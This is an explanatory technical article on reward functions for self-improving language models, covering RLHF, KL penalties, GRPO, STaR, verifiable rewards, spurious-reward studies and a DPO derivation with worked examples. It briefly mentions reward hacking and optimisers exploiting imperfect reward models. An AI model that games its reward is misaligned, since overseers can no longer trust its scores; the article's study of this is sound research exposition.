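# Reward functions for self-improving language models: direct preference optimisation, self-rewarding and related methods

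## How a reward changes a language model

A large language model is a program that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It writes by drawing one token, adding it to the text and repeating. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of web text, which makes it good at continuing documents but not much use for answering questions. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a model at this stage may continue "What is the capital of France?" with more questions about capitals. The later training that turns it into an assistant is called post-training.

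Part of post-training is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect prompts (the texts that the model has to respond to) with good answers, and train the model to imitate those answers by predicting them token by token. When developers don't want to write out ideal answers but have a way to score answers, they can train the model on a reward instead. A reward function is any rule or model that gives an answer to a prompt a number, and training on a reward makes high-scoring answers more probable.

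Researchers call a training cycle self-improvement when the model generates the answers itself and the cycle runs without people in it. The model answers a set of prompts, something scores the answers, training on the scored answers changes the model, and the changed model generates the next batch. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) requires that the loop need no ongoing human annotation and that each round build on the output of earlier ones. This broad definition allows outside verifiers, teacher models and reward models as long as the loop runs automatically once started. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines the separate subject of AI systems that carry out AI research.

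These methods generate outputs and train the model in much the same way. They differ in how they score the outputs, and the reason to expect improvement depends on the scoring. A proof checker supplies information that the model did not have. If the score is computed from the model's own probabilities, it adds no outside information, so the claim that training on it should help needs an argument.

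### Where the number comes from

Wu (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Learning from Rewards for Large Language Models*, divides rewards into human feedback and automated feedback, and counts as automated the model's critiques of its own answers, other trained models, fixed rules, knowledge bases and tools such as compilers. For self-improvement that second category is too wide. A compiler's verdict does not depend on what the model finds probable, whereas the model's verdict on its own answer obviously does. Six sources, sorted by what each one brings in from outside, cover most of the methods in use:

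| Source of the reward | What produces the number | What comes from outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Human preference | People choose between two answers to a prompt; a model fitted to their choices scores new answers | The choices |
| Known answer | A program compares the final answer with a stored correct one | The answer key |
| Judge | A language model follows a prompt that asks it to score or compare answers | The scoring instructions, and the judge too if it is a different model |
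| Agreement | A program draws many answers and rewards those that match the most common one | Only the prompts |
| Confidence | A formula turns the model's own probabilities into a score | Only the prompts |
| Outside test | A compiler, test suite or proof checker runs on the answer | The test |

### The human-feedback pipeline

Human preference is the oldest of these sources in large-scale use, and the methods developed for it also apply to the other five. The standard account is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how the team turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into a set of models called InstructGPT with the help of about 40 contractors. First, the contractors wrote example answers, and supervised fine-tuning on about 13,000 prompts produced an initial model. Next, the contractors ranked that model's answers to 33,000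 prompts, four to nine answers at a time, and the team trained a reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with learning from rewards. The model wrote answers to another 31,000 prompts, and the reward model scored them without any human labels.

Rankings break down into preference pairs, that is, two answers to one prompt with one marked as better. Nine ranked answers make 36 pairs. To get from pairs to numbers, the reward model relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, a statistical model of paired comparisons. Each answer has a reward r, and the chance that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the difference:

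$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

If two answers have the same reward, a person is equally likely to prefer either one. A difference of 1 means a 73% chance that the person prefers the answer with the higher reward, and a difference of 2 means an 88% chance. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, so rewards of 5 and 4 mean the same as rewards of 1 and 0, and a single reward has no meaning on its own.

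Training the reward model minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the person's choice. Suppose the two rewards differ by 1. The loss is 0.31 if the person chose the answer with the higher reward and 1.31 if they chose the other. Training raises the reward of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with the largest adjustments for pairs that the reward model ranks in the wrong order.

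The results made the method famous. Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times larger. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. The contractors who supplied the training data also did much of the judging, which could have biased the results, but a separate group who had supplied none of it preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. Training on the reward also had the side effect of lowering scores on several public language benchmarks, and the team had to mix ordinary pretraining updates back in to recover most of the loss.

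The reward model was imprecise. It predicted the choices of the contractors it had learned from about 72% of the time and those of other contractors about 70% of the time, which is nearly as often as the contractors agreed with each other (73%). Still, an optimiser that searches for high scores will find answers that the reward model overrates as well as good ones.

### The KL penalty and its optimum

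The usual protection is to charge the policy for moving. "Policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for whatever chooses the actions, and here it means the language model in training, seen as a probability distribution π(y|x) over whole answers y to a prompt x. Developers keep a frozen copy of the model from before the reinforcement learning, usually the fine-tuned one, and call it the reference model. The objective is then the average reward minus a penalty for the distance between the two distributions:

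$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own answers. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Beta sets how strongly this distance is penalised. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy among the kinds of answer on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from putting all its probability on a single high-reward answer.

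This objective has an exact solution, and most of what follows about rewards is easier to see with it in hand. Take the reference probability of each answer, multiply it by exp(reward/beta), and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Z(x) is just the total that does the rescaling. The proof is short. For one prompt, the objective is the policy's average of r − β log(π/π_ref). Writing r as β log exp(r/β) merges everything into one logarithm, and the objective becomes

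$$-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The second term does not depend on the policy. The first is never above zero, and equals zero only when π = π*. So π* is the optimal policy.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and only B earns a reward:

| Answer | Reward | Reference probability | Optimum at beta 1 | Optimum at beta 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
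| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| C | 0 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

At beta 1 the multiplier for B is e, about 2.72, and for the others it is 1. The weights are 0.60, 0.82 and 0.10, and dividing each by their total, 1.52, gives the fourth column. Halving beta squares the multiplier for B to 7.39. At beta 1, the optimum leaves 46% of the probability on answers worth nothing because moving more of it to B would add more penalty than reward. Staying at the reference scores 0.30 on the objective. Putting all the probability on B gives a reward of 1 and a penalty of 1.20, for a score of −0.20. The optimum scores 0.42.

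The formula limits what a model can learn from its own answers. The reward changes the relative probability of two answers only if it scores them differently. A and C have equal rewards, so A stays six times as probable as C however small beta gets. An answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever its reward. A very rare answer needs a large reward to become likely. At beta 1, an answer with a one-in-a-million probability needs a reward of about 13.8 to reach a probability of one half, if all other answers have a reward of zero.

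Repeating the loop weakens the penalty. Suppose the developer runs the loop once at beta 1, makes the resulting policy the new reference model, and runs the loop again with the same rewards. The multiplier applies twice, so the probabilities end up at 0.21, 0.76 and 0.03, the same as after a single run at beta 0.5. When the reference model is updated each round, the penalty limits how far the policy drifts in that round but not in total. The probabilities change in the same way even if B is wrong.

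### Three ways to apply a reward

Nobody can compute the optimum directly for a real model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. Choosing a token is also a discrete step, so ordinary backpropagation can't pass a gradient from the reward through the text to the parameters. Training therefore has to approximate the optimum from samples, commonly by fine-tuning on the best answers, training on preference pairs, or using a policy gradient.

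Developers often combine these methods. Tülu 3, an openly documented model from 2024, went through supervised fine-tuning on about a million examples, then training on about a million preference pairs, then reinforcement learning on roughly 10,000 prompts with rewards that a program could check. According to Lambert, DeepSeek-R1's developers first used more than 100,000 filtered reasoning samples from an earlier model to teach the new model a particular way of reasoning. They then ran large-scale reinforcement learning, filtered the resulting model's answers into a fine-tuning set of about 800,000 examples, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. In several 2026 recipes, developers train a group of specialist models, each with its own reinforcement learning, and then distil them into a single model.

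**Keeping the best answers.** The simplest method, called rejection sampling or filtered fine-tuning, draws several answers per prompt, scores them, and runs supervised fine-tuning on the best. Successful versions draw 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt. In the three-answer example, if the developer draws four answers each time and keeps the one with the highest reward, breaking ties at random, B turns up at least once with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or 0.76. A model that fitted the kept answers perfectly would give A, B and C probabilities of 0.21, 0.76 and 0.03, the same as in the beta 0.5 column. The match with 0.5 is a coincidence of the numbers chosen, but drawing more answers moves the model further from its starting point, much as lowering beta does.

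The "best" answers can be chosen for each prompt or across all prompts. Lambert compares the two rules using a table of five prompts with four scored answers each. Keeping the top answer for every prompt selects rewards of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Keeping the top five overall selects 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, with two answers to the third prompt and none to the fifth. The second rule gives a higher average reward but drops the prompt on which the model did worst. Lambert also suggests fine-tuning a second copy of the model on answers picked at random from the same pool, a control that should accompany any claim about a self-generated reward. If the copy trained on high-reward answers does no better, then either the reward or the pool of answers supplied no useful signal.

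**Training on pairs.** Filtered fine-tuning discards bad answers, while preference pairs keep them and mark them as worse. Any score can be used to make pairs, by matching a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one to the same prompt. Training then raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the best-known method of this kind and does not need a separate reward model.

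**Policy gradient.** Here the model writes answers during training and each one produces an update of its own:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A \;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The gradient on the right is the direction in which to change the parameters θ to make answer y more probable. The advantage, A, measures how much better the answer was than expected. The update makes the answer more probable if A is positive and less probable if A is negative. Using the raw reward instead of A also works on average, but it is noisy. If all rewards lie between 8 and 10, for example, every answer the model samples gets a strong push upwards, including the poor ones. Subtracting a baseline, the reward expected for this prompt, removes much of the noise without changing the average update.

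The methods differ mainly in where they get the baseline. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains a further large model just to predict it. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath work in 2024, saves that cost by drawing a group of G answers to the same prompt and comparing them with one another:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

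If a model gives four answers to a prompt, one right and three wrong, with rewards 1, 0, 0, 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433 (dividing by four; code that divides by three gets slightly smaller advantages). The right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about 1.73, and each wrong answer has −0.58. With two right and two wrong, the advantages are 1 and −1. A single right answer among sixteen has an advantage of 3.87, so rare successes have a strong effect on the model. *Part I* (2025), an examination of reinforcement-learning techniques for reasoning, explains that comparing answers to the same prompt keeps the training signal reliable even where rewards are sparse.

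Every token in an answer receives the same advantage, so a right answer that contains a bad step reinforces the bad step too. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to prompts that the model gets nearly always right or nearly always wrong, so a variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, which in the example gives advantages of 0.75 and −0.25. Lambert notes that this reduces the weight of prompts on which only one answer in the group succeeds, and that the model may have the most to learn from those prompts.

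GRPO limits the size of each step in two ways. The first, taken from PPO, is a clip on the ratio between an answer's new probability and its probability when the model wrote it. If the limit is 20%, an answer with a positive advantage stops producing updates once the ratio passes 1.2. The second is a KL penalty, which GRPO adds to the loss, whereas InstructGPT subtracted it from the reward. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) allows the penalty's weight, beta, to be zero in its statement of GRPO, and according to Lambert many set-ups for training reasoning now switch the penalty off. When beta is zero, the optimum is no longer tied to the reference model, and every policy that puts all its probability on top-scoring answers is equally good. Losing that tie is easier to accept when the reward comes from a correct answer key than when it is an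 estimate.

The formula for the advantage uses only the values of the rewards, regardless of how they were produced. If a developer replaces the answer key with a majority vote among the four answers, the same code will reinforce the majority answer, whether or not it is correct, as strongly as it previously reinforced the correct answer.

The formula works only if the rewards in a group differ. If all four answers are right, or all four wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the rewards don't change the model (a KL penalty, if there is one, still pulls the policy back towards the reference model). The training runs in *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) therefore store only samples with nonzero advantage and update the model once enough have accumulated. This avoids wasted updates but doesn't help with problems the model rarely solves. If it solves a problem once in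 a hundred tries, a group of eight contains no right answer 92% of the time.

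## Rewarding answers that are known to be correct

The baseline for every other reward is a score of 1 if the model's answer matches the answer key and 0 otherwise. People have to supply the questions and answers, but the model writes the reasoning, which nobody grades.

### Learning from correct attempts

Worked solutions are expensive to write, so datasets often pair a question with nothing more than its answer. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, had a model write the missing solutions itself. Their method, the Self-Taught Reasoner, needs a pretrained model, a set of questions with answers, and about ten worked examples. It then runs in a loop:

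1. The model reads the worked examples and a new question, and writes a rationale (its reasoning steps) followed by an answer.
2. If the answer matches the label, the program keeps the rationale.
3. If it doesn't match, the model tries again with the correct answer marked in the question. If the new rationale ends in that answer, the program keeps it and deletes the hint, as if the model had managed without one.
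4. The developers fine-tune the original model on all the rationales they kept.
5. The fine-tuned model goes back to the first step, until accuracy stops rising.

The model retries failed questions with hints because they would otherwise give it no training signal, and the loop would stall once the model could solve no new questions. Each round of fine-tuning restarts from the original model to limit overfitting.

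Zelikman and colleagues tested the loop on GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. Their tests included CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems.

| Treatment of GPT-J | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt, no training | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuning on the answers alone | 60.0% | 5.8% |
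| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

A GPT-3 model thirty times larger than GPT-J, fine-tuned on the answers alone, scored 73.0% on CommonsenseQA. Hints made more difference on addition. GPT-J began with fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right, and one round of training with hints raised that to 32%. The model does need some initial ability. GPT-2, which is older and smaller, failed to improve this way, even on addition.

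Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, ran a simpler loop on much larger models, Google's PaLM 2 family. Their method, ReST-EM, drew 32 answers to each of 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset and 64 programs for each of 2,342 coding problems from the APPS dataset. For the coding problems, test cases replaced the answer key. They kept up to ten correct answers per problem, so that easy problems would not dominate, then fine-tuned the original model on them and repeated the process. They left out the hints, which in early trials had produced many more solutions with the right answer but wrong reasoning.

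The "EM" stands for expectation-maximisation, a statistical procedure that alternates between building a target distribution and fitting a model to it. Here the target is

$$q(y \mid x) \;\propto\; r(x,y)\,\pi(y \mid x)$$

With rewards of 0 and 1, this is the model's own distribution with the wrong answers removed and the rest scaled up. The KL-penalised optimum approaches the same distribution as beta goes to zero. If answers A and B in the earlier example were both right, their probabilities would rise from 0.60 and 0.30 to 0.67 and 0.33, and A would remain twice as likely as B.

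Accuracy on MATH rose by 5.9 points for a smaller PaLM 2 model and by 6.3 for the largest. Three rounds of the loop took the largest model to 41.9%, while one round with three times as many samples reached 40.3%. On APPS, most of the gain came in the first round, and the second made the test results worse, probably because the model had overfitted to a small set of problems. Singh and colleagues also took about 5,000 questions and fine-tuned one copy of the model on a human solution to each and another on a model-written solution to each. The second copy did better, and they suspect this is because a model learns more easily from text that resembles its own.

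### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Verifiable rewards come from an answer key or an outside test. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses them in a policy gradient, so the model learns from wrong answers as well as right ones. RLVR became famous in January 2025, when Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) described DeepSeek-R1-Zero in *DeepSeek-R1*. They trained it by applying GRPO to a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, with no supervised fine-tuning beforehand. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between the required markers.

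Each training step used 32 questions with 16 answers each, and training ran for 10,400 steps, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. The developers replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, which weakened the KL penalty over the whole run. Accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A majority vote over 16 answers reached 86.7%. The answers grew much longer during training, and the model increasingly rechecked its own steps, although this training included no demonstrations of how to do so.

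R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so the full DeepSeek-R1 went through further training stages. Its scores after each stage make it fairly clear that rewarding correct answers improved its maths more than its responses to general requests. Fine-tuning on readable examples lowered the AIME score to 59.0%, and reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks brought it back to 74.0%. That same reinforcement learning raised the score on AlpacaEval, which tests responses to general requests, only from 50.1 to 55.8. Most of the later improvement on AlpacaEval came in the final stage, which added rewards from a preference model and raised the score from 62.1 to 87.6.

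Training on checked answers has become routine. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as a prevailing approach to post-training and the supply of good supervision as a bottleneck. Much of the work it covers aims to get more out of the available problems. Some methods estimate how often the model solves each problem and train on those of middling difficulty, which the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. Others use programs to generate new puzzles with their solutions, or find problems that the model keeps failing and produce more of the same type.

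### Right answers for wrong reasons

The reward depends only on the final answer, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as sound reasoning. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 10% of its attempts, always gets the right answer when it does, and otherwise picks one of five options at random. It gets the reward on 28% of attempts, and nearly two thirds of those are lucky guesses. If the answer is instead a whole number from 0 to 999, as on AIME, lucky guesses make up less than 1% of the rewarded attempts.

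When Zelikman and colleagues sampled more varied rationales instead of giving hints, the model reached more right answers through wrong reasoning, and training on that reasoning made the model worse. On addition, its written working eventually became meaningless. They considered yes-or-no questions a poor fit for the method because a model can also answer these correctly through wrong reasoning.

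One possible fix is to make every question open-ended, but *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) points out that this discards the wrong options, which people wrote to catch typical mistakes. It proposes redesigning those options so that a model with faulty reasoning is likely to choose one of them. Adding options makes a blind guess less likely to be correct, but it does not remove a model's systematic preference for some options over others.

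Tasks such as essay writing have no answer key, so Guo and colleagues used reward models for them. They used the preference reward only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps because longer training on it risked reward hacking. They describe scaling up reinforcement learning on tasks without a reliable reward as an open problem.

### Does the model learn to solve anything new?

A model's score can rise because it has learned to solve new problems or because it more reliably solves problems that it could already solve now and then. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate the two with a measure called pass@k. The model gets k attempts at each problem, and the problem counts as solved if any of them is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then

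$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

averaged over all the problems. So pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@k at large k measures how many problems are within the model's reach. Take an invented test of two problems:

| Model | Chance on problem 1 | Chance on problem 2 | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.30 | 0.02 | 16% | 55% | almost 100% |
| Trained | 0.90 | 0 | 45% | 50% | 50% |

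The trained model is far better at one attempt, yet it has lost a problem that the base model could solve with patience.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern when they compared base models with versions trained on verifiable rewards. They mostly used Alibaba's Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, along with a Llama model from Meta. The trained models solved more problems at small k, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark at tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems at 128 attempts. Tests on coding and on problems with images gave similar results. In one training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

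When a model makes hundreds of attempts at a problem, some right answers will be guesses. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's reasoning on the GSM8K problems that it solved less than 5% of the time. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one attempt had correct reasoning. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the coding results, because a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

They also checked whether the trained model's solutions were new to the base model. On AIME, the base model solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved, and it assigned high probability to the trained model's reasoning. Six training algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, produced similar results, all with single-attempt accuracy more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. By contrast, distilling DeepSeek-R1's written solutions into a 7-billion-parameter model raised its pass@k at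 every k.

There is strong evidence that these models mostly became more reliable. The loss of coverage does not follow from the reward itself, because the ideal update removes wrong answers and scales up right ones, which can only raise pass@k on each problem. In practice, training uses a handful of samples per problem, and all the problems share the same parameters. Problems that the model rarely solves usually contribute no correct sample, and updates from easier problems may make correct solutions to these problems even rarer. This is probably why the model stops solving some problems, though the experiments don't isolate the cause. Drawing 32 answers per problem instead of 8 helped slightly. Raising the sampling temperature to restore variety did not close the gap, and adding a small KL penalty made pass@128 much lower.

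Some results point the other way. Singh and colleagues found that ReST-EM improved pass@k at every k they measured. Their loop ran for only a few rounds, restarted from the base model each time and capped the number of solutions per problem, any of which might have preserved variety. In STaR's addition experiment without hints, the model was generally poor at sums of a given length until it had learned sums one digit shorter. This suggests that a longer run could extend the range of problems a model can solve, because success on easier problems makes harder ones solvable often enough to earn a reward. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum (a planned sequence of training problems) can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model.

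Yue and colleagues leave open whether scaled-up training could overtake the base model. Their conclusion is best read as applying to models of up to 32 billion parameters trained with the recipes of early 2025. How much coverage matters also depends on the use. Better pass@1 helps someone who asks a question once, but a system that can test hundreds of candidate programs may be better off with the base model.

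### When random rewards also work

If verifiable rewards mostly bring out what a model can already do, incorrect rewards might also improve its performance. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and measuring its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems from MATH. Correct rewards raised accuracy by 29.1 points, random rewards by 21.4, and rewards for answers that matched a deliberately wrong label by about 24.

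In theory, training on a random reward should not improve a model. The advantage is unrelated to the answer, so over many updates the increases and decreases in an answer's probability cancel out. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on faulty rewards, reports that the gains did not carry over to other model families. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and even Qwen's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer test.

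The clip in GRPO may explain why training on random rewards can improve a model. With a 20% limit, the clip stops pushing up a token at probability 0.1 once it reaches 0.12. A token at 0.9 would have to reach 1.08, which is impossible, so the clip never limits its rise. Both tokens can hit the limit on the way down. Random rewards can therefore favour what the model already tends to do, and *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gains to this bias. Qwen2.5-Math-7B has a strong tendency to reason in the style of computer code, which helps it with mathematics. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also describes clipped training on random rewards as mainly changing how spread out the model's probabilities are.

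Another explanation is contamination, meaning that the test problems were in the model's training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems and Llama 3.1 8B could complete 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment with random rewards, inverted rewards and wrong majority answers. On uncontaminated problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

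Contamination is a good reason to distrust the MATH-500 scores, but it does not explain why the model scored poorly before training if it had already memorised the problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training on uninformative rewards switches the model from general reasoning to retrieving stored answers. The low starting score may also be partly due to the prompt used to measure it. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao's team report that a meaningless prompt raised the same model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default Qwen prompt, with no training.

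However, memorised test answers can't be the full explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training OLMo-2 with random rewards on prompts made of random tokens, which contain no problem to remember. Final accuracy differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a maths problem came before the random tokens. The paper proposes that the instruction still elicits useful behaviour, which some random updates reinforce. The size of the effect depends on the starting model. Two versions of OLMo-2 changed by different amounts when trained on identical answers and rewards.

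*Checking the Checkers* still treats the dispute as open in October 2026. It lists model strength as a third explanation. Proponents of this explanation calculate that the clipping bias is too small to matter, and they report that random rewards improved models outside the Qwen family. The studies use different prompts, clip settings and models, so their results are hard to compare directly.

### What a claimed gain needs

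Whichever explanation is right, any claim that a new reward improves reasoning needs a second run, identical except that the rewards are random. With this control, only 7.7 of the 29.1 points gained in the Qwen experiment can be credited to the rewards being correct. The claim also needs at least one test newer than the models, and results from several model families, since a result on Qwen alone may reflect behaviour peculiar to Qwen.

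Researchers should measure the base model's score as carefully as the trained model's. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained by reinforcement learning should at least outperform its base model with a few worked examples in the prompt, which requires no training. Otherwise the training may only have taught the model to put its answer in the expected format. These controls matter even more for rewards computed without an answer key, because a random reward raised one model's score by more than 20 points.

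## How direct preference optimisation works

Most requests to a language model, such as those for a summary or advice, have no reference answer to check against, but people can still judge which of two answers is better. The InstructGPT team trained a reward model on such judgements and then used reinforcement learning to optimise the language model against it. With PPO, this second step uses four large models: the policy (the language model being trained), the reference model, the reward model and the network that predicts the baseline. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, aims for the same optimum with only the policy and the reference model. It trains the policy on a fixed set of preference pairs, much as one would train a reward model, so the policy doesn't have to generate answers during training.

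### From the optimum to the loss

The KL-penalised optimum gives the best policy for a known reward. The derivation of DPO runs that formula backwards, to find the reward for which a given policy would be the best one. The optimal policy's probability for an answer is the reference probability times exp(r/β), divided by Z(x), and taking logarithms turns this into a sum:

$$\log \pi^*(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) + \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)$$

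Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The earlier example with three answers can be used to check this. At beta 1, the probability of B rose from 0.30 to 0.54, and the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old is 0.58 (calculated from unrounded probabilities). Z was 1.52, and its logarithm is 0.42. The two logarithms add up to 1, which was B's reward. For A, the probability fell from 0.60 to 0.40, so the log ratio is −0.42 and the sum is 0, which was A's reward.

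The log ratio is easy to compute, because each model can report the probability of any given answer. Z(x) is still out of reach, but it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Write y_w for the answer that won the comparison and y_l for the one that lost. The difference is

$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \beta \log Z(x)$$

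The two Z terms cancel. They would not cancel if the answers belonged to different prompts. What remains is the probability that a person prefers y_w, written entirely in terms of the two models:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

This equation holds for the optimal policy, which nobody has. DPO puts the policy in training in its place and adjusts the parameters until the formula gives the recorded choices the highest possible probability. As with a reward model, that means minimising the average negative logarithm:

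$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)} \log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

The sum runs over all N preference pairs, and π_θ is the policy with its current parameters θ. The reference model π_ref and the function σ are the same as before. Beta is still the strength of the KL penalty, although the loss has no penalty term. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the constraint enters only through the reference model.

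Rafailov and colleagues also derive a version for full rankings of several answers. They treat a ranking as a series of choices in which the best answer is chosen first, then the best of the rest, and so on.

The equivalence with the older pipeline is exact only in theory, because it assumes that the Bradley–Terry model describes how people choose, that the preference pairs cover enough of the possible answers, and that training reaches the minimum of the loss.

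### One pair, worked through

A language model's probability for a whole answer is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, so the log-probability is a sum over tokens and usually a large negative number. Its size matters little here, since DPO only compares it with the reference model's number for the same answer. Suppose beta is 0.1 and training has already begun:

| | Better answer | Worse answer |
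|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the policy | −40 | −45 |
| Log-probability under the reference model | −42 | −44 |
| Difference | 2 | −1 |
| Implicit reward (beta times the difference) | 0.2 | −0.1 |

An answer's implicit reward is beta times the log of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. If the preferred answer's implicit reward is 0.3 higher than the rejected answer's, the modelled probability of that preference is σ(0.3), or about 57%, and the loss is −log σ(0.3), or about 0.55. At the start of training, the policy is identical to the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is about 0.69.

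The modelled preference is only 57%, even though the policy has moved far from the reference model. The policy makes the better answer 7.4 times as probable as the reference model does and the worse answer only 0.37 times as probable, so the ratio between the two has changed by a factor of 20. A modelled preference of 73% would require a factor of about 22,000 at beta 0.1, but only 2.7 at beta 1. A small beta therefore means the policy has to move further to fit the same preferences, just as a weak KL penalty lets it move further for the same reward.

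The gradient of the loss shows what training does with this pair. Write r̂ for the implicit reward. For a single pair, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)$$

Training steps go against the gradient. They push the better answer's log-probability up and the worse answer's down. Supervised fine-tuning on the better answer would only do the pushing up. The factor in front, σ(−0.3) or 0.43 for this pair, sets how hard the push is. It equals one minus the modelled preference, which makes it largest for pairs that the implicit reward puts in the wrong order:

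| Implicit reward, better minus worse | Modelled preference | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5% | 3.05 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 57% | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

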